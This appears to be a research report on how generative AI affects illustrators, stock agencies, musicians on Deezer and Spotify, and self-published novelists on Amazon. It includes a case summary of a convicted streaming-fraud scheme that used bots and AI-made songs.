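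After the launch, illustrators' uploads fell 10.1% relative to those of comic artists. The drop was 14.3% among illustrators who regularly linked to sites where they earned money and 9.4% among the rest. Uploads fell about 15% among the most prolific 1% of illustrators but rose about 7% among the less productive half. Kim and colleagues guess that some occasional artists used AI for sketches or details, which Pixiv's labels would miss.

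Viewers' attention fell much more than output. Pixiv users bookmark pictures they like, and each bookmark has a date, so the researchers could count how many a post gained each month. Illustrations gained 28% to 32% fewer bookmarks per month than they would have if they had kept pace with comics. Most illustrators kept drawing for a smaller audience, perhaps because only 2.3% of them were commercial.

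The loss was also larger where AI competed more directly. Much of the art on Pixiv depicts characters from existing franchises, and AI users favored some far more than others. For each franchise, Kim and colleagues divided monthly AI illustrations after the launch by monthly illustrations before it. The ratio was highest for the video game *Genshin Impact*, at around 0.6, and close to zero for the detective series *Detective Conan*. When a franchise's ratio was 0.5 higher, its loss of bookmarks was about 45% larger. The corresponding difference in uploads was only about 7% and could easily be due to chance.

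Illustrators adapted only slightly. Artists can attach descriptive tags such as "black hair" to help viewers find a post. The 15% of illustrators whose usual tags had attracted the most AI images reduced the share of heavily affected tags in their posts by two or three percentage points, from roughly 20%. Illustrators whose franchises were most exposed to AI images drew for an average of 0.06 more franchises per month, equivalent to about one artist in seventeen drawing for one extra franchise in a given month.

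The study gives fairly convincing evidence that AI caused the losses in attention. Illustrations and comics followed similar paths until shortly before the launch, then diverged, and the gap was widest where AI images were most common. However, bookmarks had already begun to diverge two months before the launch, when a very large comics fair may have drawn attention to comics. The study also covers only six months after the launch and does not measure income. Nobody on Pixiv was buying a stock license, so the result shows that AI images take viewers from human ones, but not how many paying customers also left.

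*Hiding From Generative AI*, a similar study by Lin of another art-sharing site, DeviantArt, found a larger effect on output. After the site introduced its own image generator in November 2022, digital artists who did not use AI published 21% fewer works than craft artists. Kim and colleagues think estimates like this overstate the typical effect because they rely on popular, prolific artists. On the day it introduced the generator, DeviantArt also began using its members' art as training data by default. Some artists may therefore have published less to keep their work out of the training set, as photographers whose pictures were used to train AI did in another study, rather than because of competition.

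### Agency revenue

Stock agencies' financial accounts include repeat sales and sales of old pictures, which Goldberg and Lam could not measure. But the accounts do not separate AI's effect from everything else that affects the business.

Getty Images' revenue from "creative" pictures, the general stock that advertisers and designers use, fell 2.6% from a year earlier to $127.4 million in the second quarter of 2026, according to its *Form 8-K* (2026). Revenue from editorial pictures of news, sport and entertainment rose 9.2% to $96.5 million. This looks like the contrast between the open markets and the brand markets, with AI reducing revenue from the pictures it can most easily imitate.

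But three quarters earlier the pattern was reversed. Creative revenue grew by 8.4% and editorial revenue fell by 3.7%, according to Subscription Insider's *Getty Images Q3* (2025). On a call with investors, Getty Images (2025) attributed part of the creative growth to the Olympics. Getty splits the fee for combined subscriptions between creative and editorial according to what customers use. Customers had used more sports pictures during the 2024 Paris Games and then returned to their normal habits. The football World Cup, which began in June 2026, may likewise have raised editorial revenue in the second quarter of 2026, so neither quarter alone is good evidence about AI.

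Over the year to June 2026, the number of the agency's customers with annual subscriptions fell by 25% to 240,000, and the number of customers who bought anything fell by 10%. Paid downloads fell by only 2.8%, so the customers who left must mostly have been small. The number of images grew by 5.7%. Paid downloads per image therefore fell by about 8%, which is bad for contributors even when the agency's sales barely change.

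Getty's chief executive, Craig Peters, partly blames AI, but for its growing effect on customers who arrive through search, according to StockStory's *The Top 5 Analyst Questions From Getty Images’s Q2 Earnings Call* (2026). If people ask a chatbot instead of a search engine, fewer will come across Getty's cheaper site, iStock. Photographers could then lose sales even if nobody used an AI picture instead.

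Getty and some of its subsidiaries filed for bankruptcy protection on October 21, 2026, according to Earnings Feed's *Getty Images Holdings, Inc.: files chapter 11 and secures $143,000,000 DIP* (2026). Weaker stock sales may have made Getty's debt harder to manage, but they did not create most of it. The company owed $2.1 billion in June. It had paid $110.9 million that spring after losing a lawsuit over warrants, which are rights to buy its shares, and had borrowed heavily for its failed merger with Shutterstock. In *The Getty Family and Koch Equity Development Commit to Equity Investment* (2026), Getty describes the restructuring as a way to deal with its debt and legal liabilities, and expects to keep paying contributors as usual.

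Shutterstock's revenue is also hard to interpret. The company bought a rival library, Envato, in 2024. It also licenses pictures to AI developers and shares some of that money with contributors through a fund. Growth in total revenue could therefore hide a fall in ordinary photo sales.

*The Silent Collapse*, by CEPIC, a trade association for picture agencies, projects that AI could cost the world's stock-image business $232 million to $698 million a year. The projection assumes that AI displaces 5% to 15% of demand, so it isn't evidence that AI does displace that much. CEPIC also cites a survey by the Society of Authors, a British writers' and illustrators' union, in which 26% of illustrators said by early 2024 that they had lost work to AI. Illustrators can't always know why a regular client stopped hiring them, though, and those who have lost work may be more likely to answer such a survey.

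### Artists' jobs and pay

*The Labor Market Effect of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Artists*, by the Arizona State University economist Christos Makridis, finds little sign so far that American artists' earnings have fallen, as they eventually should if buyers were abandoning human artists in general. Makridis ranked artistic occupations by the share of their tasks that a large language model could do or help with, then compared the more exposed occupations with the less exposed ones before and after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. His main data cover 2017 through 2024 and come from employers' payroll reports and a large household survey that includes the self-employed, according to the W. P. Carey School of Business' *Post-ChatGPT* (2026).

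In the Association for Cultural Economics International's *Creative Work in the Age of Generative AI*, Makridis reports that pay in occupations more exposed to generative AI did not fall relative to pay in other occupations, and some estimates show it rising slightly. Some estimates also show slower employment growth in exposed occupations, but with considerable uncertainty. Working hours changed more clearly than pay, and Makridis suggests that artists may be doing more drafts and coordination without earning more. He warns that these results don't prove there is no risk of displacement.

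Like Goldberg and Lam's, this design is meant to estimate a causal effect, but it is poorly suited to the question about stock images. The ranking measures exposure to language models, so occupations that are mostly writing rank high. Photographers may rank low even though image generators compete with them directly. They would then be in the comparison group, and their losses would make the exposed occupations appear to fare better than they did.

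Stock photography is also a small part of many contributors' income. If a wedding photographer's stock income fell from $100 to $70 a month, that 30% loss would barely show up in a national survey of artists' pay. Makridis's findings are therefore compatible with a sharp fall in stock sales, but they count against the claim that generative AI had already caused a general collapse in artists' earnings by 2024.

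### What would settle the question

The most useful experiment would take place inside a stock library. The one Goldberg and Lam studied already lets buyers filter results by whether AI made the images. It could hide AI images from a randomly chosen half of its buyers for several months. Both groups would have the same human-made pictures to choose from, so any difference in how much human work they bought would reflect only buyers' choices. Suppose buyers who saw AI images licensed 20% fewer human-made ones, and human sales had fallen by 28% overall. The rest of the fall would come from artists leaving, which would have cut the remaining sales by about 10%, since 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

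The experiment would miss buyers who cancel their subscriptions and generate their own pictures, and buyers who arrive from other libraries. To track them, researchers would need records of what the same companies spend on several libraries, on commissioned photographs and on image generators. A company that spends $300 less on stock pictures and $240 more on an image generator has replaced human work as surely as one that downloads an AI image from a library.

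To measure income, researchers would need each contributor's royalty payments over several years, for both old and new pictures. They could then separate photographers who quit from those who now sell AI images, and check whether the ones who stayed are earning less. Libraries already keep these records to pay royalties.

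## Does a flood of new works shrink each creator's share of a shared pool?

AI tracks have barely reduced each musician's share of royalties on Deezer so far. They make up about half of new uploads to the French streaming service but probably less than half a percent of the plays that earn royalties. On Amazon, by contrast, the average new self-published novel earned less at launch in 2025 than in 2023. Novels with no AI text also earned less, and competition from AI books is a plausible cause. Neither result generalizes easily to other platforms, because Deezer keeps AI tracks out of its recommendations and the Amazon study has no sales records for books published before 2023.

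### Half of Deezer's new music

Deezer scans incoming tracks for the output of song generators such as Suno and Udio. In January 2025 it flagged about 10,000 fully AI-made tracks a day. By October 2026 it was receiving nearly 90,000 a day, according to the company's *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026).

The figures below come from announcements by Deezer (2025) and, for January 2026, from Music Business Worldwide's *Deezer* (2026). The last column is an estimate. For example, if 75,000 AI tracks are 44% of a day's uploads, the total is about 170,000, which leaves about 95,000 other tracks.

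| Month | AI tracks a day | Share of uploads | Other tracks a day (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 30,000 | 28% | 77,000 |
| November 2025 | 50,000 | 34% | 97,000 |
| January 2026 | 60,000 | 39% | 94,000 |
| April 2026 | 75,000 | 44% | 95,000 |
| October 2026 | 90,000 | 50% (peak days) | 90,000 |

Other uploads have stayed between about 90,000 and 97,000 a day since November 2025, so AI tracks seem to have added to human ones rather than replaced them. By contrast, contributors to the stock library Goldberg and Lam studied uploaded fewer human-made images after AI images arrived.

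The true number of AI tracks is probably higher than Deezer's count. Michigan Public (2025) reported that Deezer's researchers acknowledge their detector recognizes only certain generators and that people can get around it. Deezer also counts only tracks made entirely by AI, which excludes songs with a human singer over a generated backing track. Deezer (2026) flagged 13.4 million tracks in 2025, and the total had passed 42 million by August 2026. At the daily rates above, new uploads would explain only about 18 million of the 29 million tracks added to the total in those eight months. The rest may be older tracks that an improved detector caught later.

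Fully AI-made tracks get only 1% to 3% of all streams on Deezer, and the company found that up to 85% of those streams in 2025 were fraudulent. Deezer pays no royalties on streams it identifies as fraudulent. If 85% of them are still fraudulent, genuine listening to AI tracks makes up about 0.15% to 0.45% of all streams, and these tracks would get roughly €1.50 to €4.50 of every €1,000 in royalties.

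"Up to 85%" is a maximum, so the genuine share of AI streams may have been higher in some months. Even if every AI stream were genuine, AI tracks would take at most 3% of the pool. *AI-generated music now makes up 44% of new songs on Deezer* (The Star, 2026) reports the same 1–3% range for April 2026, although the share could have doubled within that range.

Listeners probably aren't rejecting AI tracks by ear. In a Deezer-commissioned survey of 9,000 people in eight countries, 97% failed a blind test with two AI songs and one human song. Three songs prove little about music in general, but the result suggests that AI tracks go unplayed mainly because few people come across them or look for them. Manuel Moussallam, Deezer's head of research, told Michigan Public that his team had wondered whether the uploads came from a new musical scene or a change in young people's taste, but found that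 much of the music was essentially spam.

### What happens when a service misses the fraud

Deezer's low figure depends on how well it filters out fraud as well as on what people listen to. Suppose a service has a €1 million pool and one billion plays, AI tracks get 3% of the plays, and 85% of those plays are fake. If the service removes the fake plays, AI tracks earn about €4,600. If it misses them all, AI tracks earn €30,000, and human musicians lose about six and a half times as much. If AI tracks get only 1% of plays, they earn about €1,500 with the fake plays removed and €10,000 without.

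A service with weak controls would probably lose more than this, because bot operators have a strong incentive to move to a service that pays them.

Streaming fraud works because a pro-rata pool pays by the number of plays, so an account's plays can earn far more than its subscription costs. Michael Smith, a musician from North Carolina, ran the best-documented scheme from about 2017 to 2024. US Department of Justice prosecutors described it in detail in the indictment, *United States of America v. Michael Smith* (2024).

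Smith first created fake listeners by buying thousands of email addresses and paying people to register streaming accounts under invented names. He mostly chose family plans, which cost the least per person, and paid with debit cards also obtained under invented names. He then opened the accounts in browser tabs on rented cloud computers, where small programs played his songs continuously. He connected through virtual private networks, which disguise a computer's location, to hide that he controlled all of the accounts from his home.

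In October 2017 Smith emailed himself an estimate of the returns. He had 1,040 accounts, each could play about 636 songs a day, and he expected half a cent per play, for a total of $3,307 a day, or about $1.2 million a year. Each account would earn about $95 a month and, if a family plan for six people cost $18 a month, would cost him $3 a month.

He still needed many songs, because a billion plays of one track would have alerted the services. Spread across tens of thousands of tracks, those plays would look like the streams of many minor musicians with a few fans each. "I can't run the bots without content," he wrote in 2019. His own catalog was too small, and so was a music publicist's.

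From 2018 the head of an AI music company supplied Smith with thousands of songs a week, in return for 15% of their streaming revenue or $2,000 a month, whichever was greater. Smith gave the songs randomly generated titles such as "Zygotic Washstands" and credited them to performers such as "Calm Baseball". If his bots' 661,440 daily plays were spread over 100,000 songs, each song would get fewer than seven plays a day. The supply of AI songs allowed a larger scheme by making the bots harder to detect, and it did not matter whether anyone liked the music.

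At the scheme's height, Smith had as many as 10,000 accounts at a time, according to Compton's *Man used AI songs and 10,000 bots to collect $8M* (2026). His bots produced 80.9 million plays in one month of 2023, as WSOC TV reported in *Cornelius man sentenced to prison for streaming music fraud scheme* (2026). Spotify's later minimum of 1,000 streams a year per song would have slowed him but not stopped him. At the 2023 pace, 300,000 songs would each get more than 3,000 plays a year across all the services he used. He could have met Spotify's minimum by using fewer songs there, though this would have raised his risk of being caught.

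Smith pleaded guilty in March 2026 to conspiracy to commit wire fraud, and on October 6 a federal judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison, according to the US Department of Justice's *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison* (2026). Prosecutors had asked for close to four years. He also agreed to return $8 million, less than the $10 million or more alleged in the indictment. His was the first US conviction for streaming fraud, according to Cooke's *Music industry welcomes eighteen month prison sentence for streaming fraudster* (2026). In 2024, a Danish court had sentenced a man to 18 months for using bots to play 689 tracks, according to Music Business Worldwide.

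Smith's lawyers argued that he had hardly affected any artist or songwriter, which is close to true for any one musician. He collected a little over $1 million a year on average, while Spotify alone paid out $10 billion in 2024, so a musician who earned $10,000 a year from streaming lost about a dollar a year. Musicians as a group still lost millions. The larger worry is how many other people do the same, and Deezer's fraud figure is a better guide to that than one conviction because it covers every AI track the company detected.

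### The forecast of a 24% loss by 2028

Deezer's numbers are far below what songwriters' representatives expected. CISAC, the confederation of collecting societies, warned in *Global economic study shows human creators’ future at risk from generative AI* (2024) that 24% of music creators' revenue would be at risk by 2028. It had commissioned the forecast from the consulting firm PMP Strategy, whose *Study on the economic impact of Generative AI* (2024) put the loss at €4 billion in 2028 and €10 billion over five years. According to MusicRadar, the firm expected AI music to account for around 60% of music libraries' revenue and about 20% of streaming platforms' revenue by 2028.

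PMP Strategy based its projections on assumptions, not measured losses. It drew those assumptions from interviews with about 50 people in the music and audiovisual industries in the summer of 2024 and from workshops with CISAC's members. CISAC and the collecting societies, whose members' royalties were at stake, helped validate them. The forecast could still be right, but it is better read as an informed warning than as an estimate of damage.

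For AI tracks to reach the forecast 20% of streaming revenue by 2028, their share on Deezer, excluding fraud, would have to grow more than fortyfold in about two years. Even the 3% share that includes fraud would have to grow almost sevenfold. A service that recommended AI music freely might come closer to the forecast than Deezer will, but no published measurement shows streaming on track to reach it.

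Royalty collections are a weaker test, and less reassuring than they first appear. Collecting societies took in a record €15.5 billion for 2025, up 11.3% (Schlinger, 2026, *CISAC meldet zum 100. weltweite Rekordeinnahmen bei Tantiemen*). But about 52% of the increase came from counting the Mechanical Licensing Collective, a large American collector, for the first time. Without it, growth was about 5.4%, down from more than 6% in 2024 and more than 7% in 2023. US recorded music revenue rose 6.9% in the first half of 2026 (Connelly, 2026, *RIAA Reports $6 Billion In Mid-Year Recorded Music Revenue*).

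Growth like this cannot refute the forecast, which compares creators' income with what they would have earned without AI. Suppose losses grow by the same percentage each year, reaching €4 billion in 2028 and totaling €10 billion over the five years. The loss would then be about €1.1 billion in 2025, roughly €400 million more than in 2024, which would take almost three percentage points off growth in 2025. Collections rose 5.4%, but without AI they might have risen 8%, or the same 5.4%, and the totals cannot show which.

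The forecast for music libraries is more believable than the one for streaming, though nobody seems to have tested it. People who buy background music for a video resemble people who buy stock pictures, and sales of human-made pictures fell by 28% at the library Goldberg and Lam studied.

### AI novels on Amazon

Evidence of dilution is stronger for books. In *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied 14,419 self-published novels released on Amazon between January 2023 and March 2026. They excluded books with almost no sales, then sampled at random within each of eight genres, including romance and science fiction. One of the five largest US publishers supplied daily sales figures.

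The researchers ran the full text of every book through Pangram, a commercial AI detector, passage by passage. They classed a book as having "substantial" AI text if the detector flagged more than 25% of its passages, and "light" AI text if it flagged fewer. None of the books carried a disclosure about whether they contained AI text.

| AI text in the book | Share of books | Share of copies sold | Share of revenue |
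|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 71.7% | 72.5% |
| Light | 17.1% | 16.2% | 16.2% |
| Substantial | 20.0% | 12.1% | 11.3% |

An average book with substantial AI text therefore earned about half as much as an average book with none. The pattern held when Chakrabarty and colleagues raised the cutoff from 25% to more than half of passages flagged. Those books made up 15.0% of titles and 7.1% of revenue.

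The light group is less reliable than the others because a single flagged passage is enough to put a book there. Pangram wrongly flags about 0.04% of human texts in its own tests. If the same rate applied to each passage, a human-written novel of 200 passages would have about an 8% chance of being placed in the light group.

Although books with substantial AI text sold poorly on average, their share of copies sold rose from almost zero in early 2023 to about 20% in the second quarter of 2026. By the end of that period, they also made up 31% of the books newly entering the top 25 in their genre. The rankings cover only the researchers' sample, so a "top 25" romance may have been far down Amazon's own list.

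Before Amazon's commission, the most successful AI book earned $643,000 on 80,431 copies in its first year, and each of the top 15 earned at least $220,000. But of 824 author names that released a book with substantial AI text, only 311 published more books per month afterward. Of the 385 that released further AI books, 287 increased their output. Some writers use several names, so the study may understate how much the busiest writers publish.

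The best-selling AI books also had wording unusually close to that of existing books. Chakrabarty and colleagues looked for expressions of at least five words that appear in no more than five volumes of Google Books and nowhere in a huge sample of the web. These made up 45.0% of the text in the 50 top-earning books with substantial AI text, compared with 37.7% in the 50 top-earning books with none. Novels that won or were nominated for major literary prizes averaged 19.1%. The measure doesn't show that any book copied another, but it fits the idea that successful AI novels compete by offering readers more of what they already like.

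### How much of the growth is real

Chakrabarty and colleagues report that the number of published books in their sample grew 38.3-fold between the first quarter of 2023 and the first quarter of 2026. The number of books selling in a given quarter grew 19.2-fold, but quarterly revenue grew only 8.9-fold, so revenue per selling book fell by more than half.

These multiples exaggerate the change. The sample contains only books published since January 2023, so the catalog starts with just three months of releases and grows every quarter. Even if authors published the same number of books each quarter, the catalog would be 13 times its starting size by the 13th quarter. It reached 38.3 times its starting size, so the average quarter had about 2.9 times as many releases as the first.

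The fall in revenue per selling book has the same problem. Suppose authors publish 1,000 novels a quarter, and each novel earns $1,000 in its first quarter and $100 in every quarter after that. In the first quarter, the average is $1,000 per book. In the thirteenth, 13,000 books earn $2.2 million, or about $169 each. Revenue per selling book has fallen by 83% even though no author is worse off, because the later average includes older books that are past their first quarter.

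Chakrabarty and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing launch cohorts over the same amount of time. For each book, they added up revenue from any advance orders and the first 90 days on sale. Between the 2023 and 2025 cohorts, average revenue fell in six of the eight genres, and among books with no AI text it fell in seven. The second result matters more, because adding many poorly selling AI books would lower the overall average even if human authors earned as much as before.

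Dilution is a reasonable explanation, but the comparison doesn't rule out others. Average launch revenue for all three groups rose in 2024 and fell in 2025 while the AI share of new releases was climbing, so AI can't be the only influence. Some authors may also have started using AI and so left the group with no AI text. If those authors sold better than the rest, the group's average would fall even if no one lost a sale, much as the departure of weaker photographers could raise the average quality of human-made pictures.

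The results for fantasy and horror, which the study treats as one genre, give some support to the AI explanation. AI text appeared latest and was least common in this genre, where the average launch revenue of books with no AI text rose by 35%. A slump across the whole ebook market should have hurt this genre too. But this is only one genre, and a fashion for fantasy novels would produce the same result.

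In months when few of a genre's releases were AI books, books with no AI text held about 88% of its top 25 places, compared with about 63% where AI books were most common. The drop is weak evidence of whether human authors earned less, because AI books would take more of the top places by chance alone if they made up more of the catalog.

### Kindle Unlimited

Losses were larger in genres where a larger share of books were in Kindle Unlimited (now called Kindle Plus). Chakrabarty and colleagues found that in the genres that relied most on the subscription, books with no AI text had a smaller lead over books with substantial AI text than in the genres that relied on it least. The lead was 8.5 percentage points smaller in copies sold and 8.4 points smaller in revenue.

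A subscription could plausibly have this effect. A reader who pays $4.99 for a novel has reason to be careful about unknown authors, while a subscriber can give up on one after ten pages and pay nothing extra. But the comparison splits eight genres into groups and drops the middle ones, leaving only a few on each side. Those genres also differ in other ways, such as how fast their fans read, and the researchers don't claim that the subscription caused the difference.

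The study also doesn't measure whether AI books reduced what Amazon pays per page. Its sales data don't separate purchases from subscription reading, and it calculates revenue by multiplying copies by the consumer price. If a borrowed $4.99 novel is counted as a sale, it adds $4.99 to the calculated revenue, but its author earns about $1.29 from a subscriber who reads all 300 pages. Human authors could be losing more or less than the revenue figures suggest, depending on whether Amazon enlarged its monthly fund as AI books drew more readers.

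### An earlier study of AI books

The economists Imke Reimers and Joel Waldfogel, whose *Digital Renaissance* underlies the optimists' case, also studied AI books. According to Chakrabarty and colleagues, Reimers and Waldfogel found in a 2026 working paper that the number of new releases almost tripled after 2022 and that books flagged as AI got lower ratings and sold less than human-written ones. That increase is close to the 2.9-fold rise implied by the Amazon sample, although the two figures start from different dates and cover different sets of books.

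Reimers and Waldfogel tested only 1,000-word previews, so their AI group probably misses some books that the full-text method would catch, such as those whose authors wrote the opening chapter and left the rest to a chatbot. Their study also looked at how the AI books themselves performed, while Chakrabarty and colleagues looked at what happened to the books around them, so the two sets of findings are compatible. If AI triples the number of new books, and the added ones sell half as well as the rest, the added books still account for half of all sales. Human authors then keep their income only if readers spend twice as much.

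### Why novels and songs differ

Part of the gap between the two markets comes from what each study compares AI works with. Deezer compares AI tracks with everything its users play, including decades of famous songs. Chakrabarty and colleagues compare AI books only with other recent, self-published genre novels, their closest competitors. If a tenth of Deezer's plays went to tracks that independent musicians released in the past three years, and AI tracks got 0.45% of all plays, AI plays would equal 4.5% of the plays those musicians' recent tracks received. That is still less than the 11.3% of revenue that AI novels earn in the Amazon sample, but the gap is much smaller.

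The definitions of AI-made work also differ. A novel with 30% of its passages flagged as AI-written counts as an AI book, while Deezer doesn't count songs that are only partly AI-made.

The markets for music and books probably still differ. People play a favorite song hundreds of times, so a new track competes with music that its listeners already love. Most people read a mystery or romance once and then want another like it, which creates steady demand for new titles. Amazon's sales rankings also help an AI novel that sells well in its first week attract more buyers, while Deezer doesn't recommend AI tracks, however often people play them.

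### Data that would settle the question

Outsiders know much less about other music services because, as of April 2026, Deezer was the only one that labeled AI music and published figures for it, according to SoundGuys' *Nearly half of all new music uploaded to Deezer is AI-generated* (2026). Spotify could settle most of the question by publishing the share of royalties it pays to AI tracks each month, after removing fraud. If the pool is fixed, that share equals the percentage of royalties human musicians lose. To settle the rest, Spotify would need to show whether AI music attracts extra subscribers.

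A breakdown by genre would show who loses most. If ambient music got 2% of all plays, AI tracks got 0.45%, and every AI play replaced an ambient one, ambient musicians would lose more than a fifth of their plays, while rock bands would lose almost nothing. Researchers could start without Spotify's help, because Deezer has released a tool that detects AI tracks in playlists on other major services, and Spotify displays play counts for individual tracks. Those counts may include plays by bots that Spotify hasn't caught, so they cannot show how much of the listening is genuine.

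Measuring dilution on YouTube requires different figures for different kinds of video. YouTube pays makers of longer videos a share of the advertising revenue from their own videos, so an AI video reduces a human creator's income only if viewers or advertisers choose it instead. For Shorts, its short vertical videos, YouTube pools the advertising revenue and divides it largely by views. Dilution there could be calculated directly from the AI share of Shorts views and the growth of the pool, if YouTube published both.

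The most useful data from Amazon would be monthly pages read, split by how much AI text each book contains, and the size of the Kindle fund. Amazon could sort the books by checking authors' AI disclosures with a detector. Researchers would also need the full royalties, including those from older books, of individual authors who were publishing before 2023. If authors who never used AI lost income in the genres with the most AI books but not in others, dilution would be much harder to dispute.

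## Do platforms steer listeners to cheaper music, and does that weaken artists?

Spotify has put music that costs it less on many of its background playlists, and its staff tracked how much listening that music attracted. The company denies trying to increase that listening. The harm to artists is harder to establish because, in theory, a platform that could steer listeners can get lower royalties from every supplier without doing so. Not all artists lose, since independent labels received a growing share of the promotion on Spotify's new-release playlists between 2017 and 2020, and their music probably costs the company less than the major labels' does.

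### How Perfect Fit Content reached the playlists

Rumors that Spotify was filling its mood playlists with cheap music by invented artists reached the general press in the summer of 2017. Spotify said it was "categorically untrue, full stop" that it was making the tracks itself, but it did not deny putting them on its playlists. Later that year the music writer David Turner used streaming data to show that Brian Eno, Jon Hopkins and other well-known artists had largely disappeared from the "Ambient Chill" playlist. Tracks from Epidemic Sound, a Swedish company that supplies background music for videos and shops, had replaced them.

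In 2022 the Swedish newspaper Dagens Nyheter compared streaming data with records from STIM, a collecting society, and found about twenty songwriters behind more than 500 artist names. Its technology editor later showed Liz Pelly the Spotify page of Ekfat, whose invented biography described a conservatory-trained Icelandic producer who released music only on cassette until 2019. One Ekfat track has more than four million streams.

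Pelly's investigation for Harper's, based on interviews with former employees and musicians and on internal records and messages, helped explain why such tracks kept appearing. In the mid-2010s Spotify was paying out some 70% of its revenue and had yet to make a profit. According to a source close to the company, its own research showed that many users wanted a soundtrack for studying or dinner rather than a particular artist. Spotify had tested Perfect Fit Content (PFC) for at least a year before editors first heard of it in 2017, when managers described it as one way to become profitable. A few months later, the screen where editors tracked each playlist's plays, skips and saves had a new column showing how far the playlist had adopted music "commissioned to fit a certain playlist/mood with improved margins".

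One former employee recalled that managers first sent links to tracks and said there was "no pressure" to use them, then became more insistent. By 2023 a ten-person team called Strategic Programming handled PFC and monitored several hundred playlists. More than 150 of these, including "Deep Focus" and "Bossa Nova Dinner", consisted almost entirely of PFC. At least a dozen companies supplied it. One of them, Queenstreet, belongs to two Swedish pop songwriters and was taking in more than $10 million a year, according to Swedish press reports from 2022.

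Spotify disputes parts of this account, and the evidence is stronger for some parts than for others.

| Claim | Evidence | Spotify's position |
|---|---|---|
| Spotify licensed playlist music that gave it better margins | Internal records | Licenses this music from rightsholders like any other |
| A team tracked this music's share of plays and discussed how to raise it | Internal messages | Denies trying to raise it and calls itself "data driven" |
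| Managers pressed editors to use it | Former employees, plus a message asking staff to "prioritize" a new supplier | Denies encouraging editors to add it |
| Editors objected, and Spotify brought in others who minded less | Former employees | Denies that editors were discontented |
| Spotify made the tracks itself | Speculation in 2017 | Denies it, and Pelly's reporting points to outside companies |

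Spotify also replied that none of its agreements promise a place on a playlist. It described listening to these suppliers as "consistent, and low, over the past decade", according to MIDiA Research's *Background music is a short-term win for DSPs* (DSPs, or digital service providers, are streaming services). The company gave no figure. A low share of all listening could still be a high share of one kind of music. If PFC had 2% of all plays on Spotify and background instrumental music had 8%, PFC would have a quarter of the plays that ambient, jazz and piano players compete for. The claim that listening was consistent is harder to reconcile with staff messages about quarterly growth, unless the same suppliers were already as popular before the program began.

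Who gets the money depends on the rate Spotify agrees on with the production company and the fee that company separately agrees on with the musician. Suppose a service has a €1 million pool, and PFC takes 3% of plays from other musicians at half the usual rate. Those musicians lose €30,000, the production companies collect €15,000, and the service saves €15,000. A musician on a full buyout gets none of the production companies' €15,000. The half rate is an illustration, since Spotify has not published what it pays these companies.

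### What the hired musicians earned

A composer who made electronic tracks for Epidemic Sound told Harper's that his payments were usually about $1,700. Epidemic bought the tracks outright but split the streaming royalties equally with him. Those royalty checks were still smaller than the ones for his other music. He also gave up the royalties that songwriters earn when television, radio and public venues use their music, because Epidemic does not work with members of the organizations that collect them.

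He took the job because he needed one, and it paid better than even successful independent labels did. Epidemic required him to release the tracks under his own name, and his Spotify profile grew when playlists included them. But playlist listeners rarely explored the rest of his music.

The ambient musician whose track drew millions of streams did worse. Each recording took him only a few hours, and the money seemed good at first. He made a couple of thousand dollars in all from a handful of tracks, released under several aliases, and he owned neither the recordings nor the publishing rights. MIDiA Research compares such deals to Tin Pan Alley, the New York songwriting business of the early twentieth century. Its writers also sold songs for flat fees, but they could put their names on them, and several became famous.

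These accounts come from a few musicians who agreed to talk to a journalist, so we cannot use them to estimate what library composers earn on average. Composers who supply PFC gain fees they might not otherwise have had, while ambient and jazz musicians who used to fill the same playlists lose plays. A survey of library composers alone could therefore show rising income even if musicians as a group earned less.

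Humans recorded most of this music, and AI could lower its cost much further. The jazz musician Pelly interviewed usually recorded with a pianist, a bassist, a drummer and a studio engineer. A song generator needs none of them. The instructions for a session were to imitate existing playlists and avoid anything challenging, and they would also work as a prompt.

Epidemic says it plans to let its composers use AI tools and has promised that technology will never replace them. If the tools let composers produce twice as many tracks in the same time, then unless customers want twice as many, Epidemic will need fewer composers or can offer less per track, even if it keeps its promise to use only human ones. *Music platforms are betting on human slop* (Geudens, 2026) reports that Spotify's rule against recommending "AI Persona" profiles took effect in mid-September. The rule may slow a complete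 switch to synthetic tracks, but it may not cover a composer who uses AI for only part of a track.

### How a threat to steer lowers everyone's royalties

PFC took plays directly from some musicians. *Streaming Platform and Strategic Recommendation Bias* (Bourreau and Gaudin, 2018) uses a model to show that steering can also hurt suppliers who keep all their plays.

The model has one streaming service and two music suppliers, A and B. Each supplier charges the service a royalty per unit of listening. Subscribers pay a flat fee and differ in taste, so one may want 80% of her music from A and 20% from B, while another wants half from each. Every subscriber would pay up to v for a service that delivers exactly the right mix. With any other mix, a subscriber's loss is

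t × (share of A received − share of A wanted)²

The number t measures how much people mind. It would be high for fans who come to hear one singer and low for people who want quiet music while they work.

The suppliers set their royalties first. The service then chooses its subscription price and recommendations, and finally people decide whether to subscribe. No supplier can charge more than v, perhaps because other suppliers would then step in.

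Let v be €10 and t be 4. If the service always gives subscribers the mix they want, it can charge them €10, and it buys half its listening from each supplier whatever the price. Both suppliers therefore charge €10, each earns €5 per subscriber, and the service makes no profit.

Now suppose the service can choose its recommendations with costs in mind. If B charges more than A, the service gives everyone more of A than they would like and cuts the subscription price a little to keep them. The most profitable shift is

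extra share of A = gap in royalties ÷ (gap in royalties + 2t)

up to the point where a subscriber hears nothing but A. If A charges €8 and B still charges €10, the gap is 2 and the shift is 2 ÷ (2 + 8), or 20 percentage points. Someone who wanted half of each now gets 70% A, and B's share of all listening falls from 50% to 32%. The subscription price drops by only 16 cents, to €9.84.

A gains by cutting its royalty, since it earns 68% of €8, or €5.44, instead of €5. But B's income falls to €3.20, so B has a reason to cut its royalty too. In the model, they set royalties at the same time, each expecting the other to reason this way, and both end up charging €4, the value of t. Neither can earn more by changing its royalty alone. If A charged €3, it would get about 60% of the listening and earn €1.81, less than the €2 it earns at €4. If it charged €5, it would earn €1.98.

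When both suppliers receive a €4 royalty, the service has no cheaper option to favor, so it recommends to each subscriber exactly the mix they want. Both suppliers have lost €3 per subscriber without any steering, so an outsider who checked the recommendations for bias would find none.

Bourreau and Gaudin also consider a service that owns supplier A and pays nothing for A's music. With the same numbers, the per-subscriber results for the three cases are as follows.

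| | Neutral recommendations | Service can steer | Service can steer and owns A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's royalty | €10 | €4 | €0 |
| B's royalty | €10 | €4 | €8 |
| B's share of listening | 50% | 50% | 12.5% |
| B's income | €5 | €2 | €1 |
| Service's profit | €0 | €6 | €8 |

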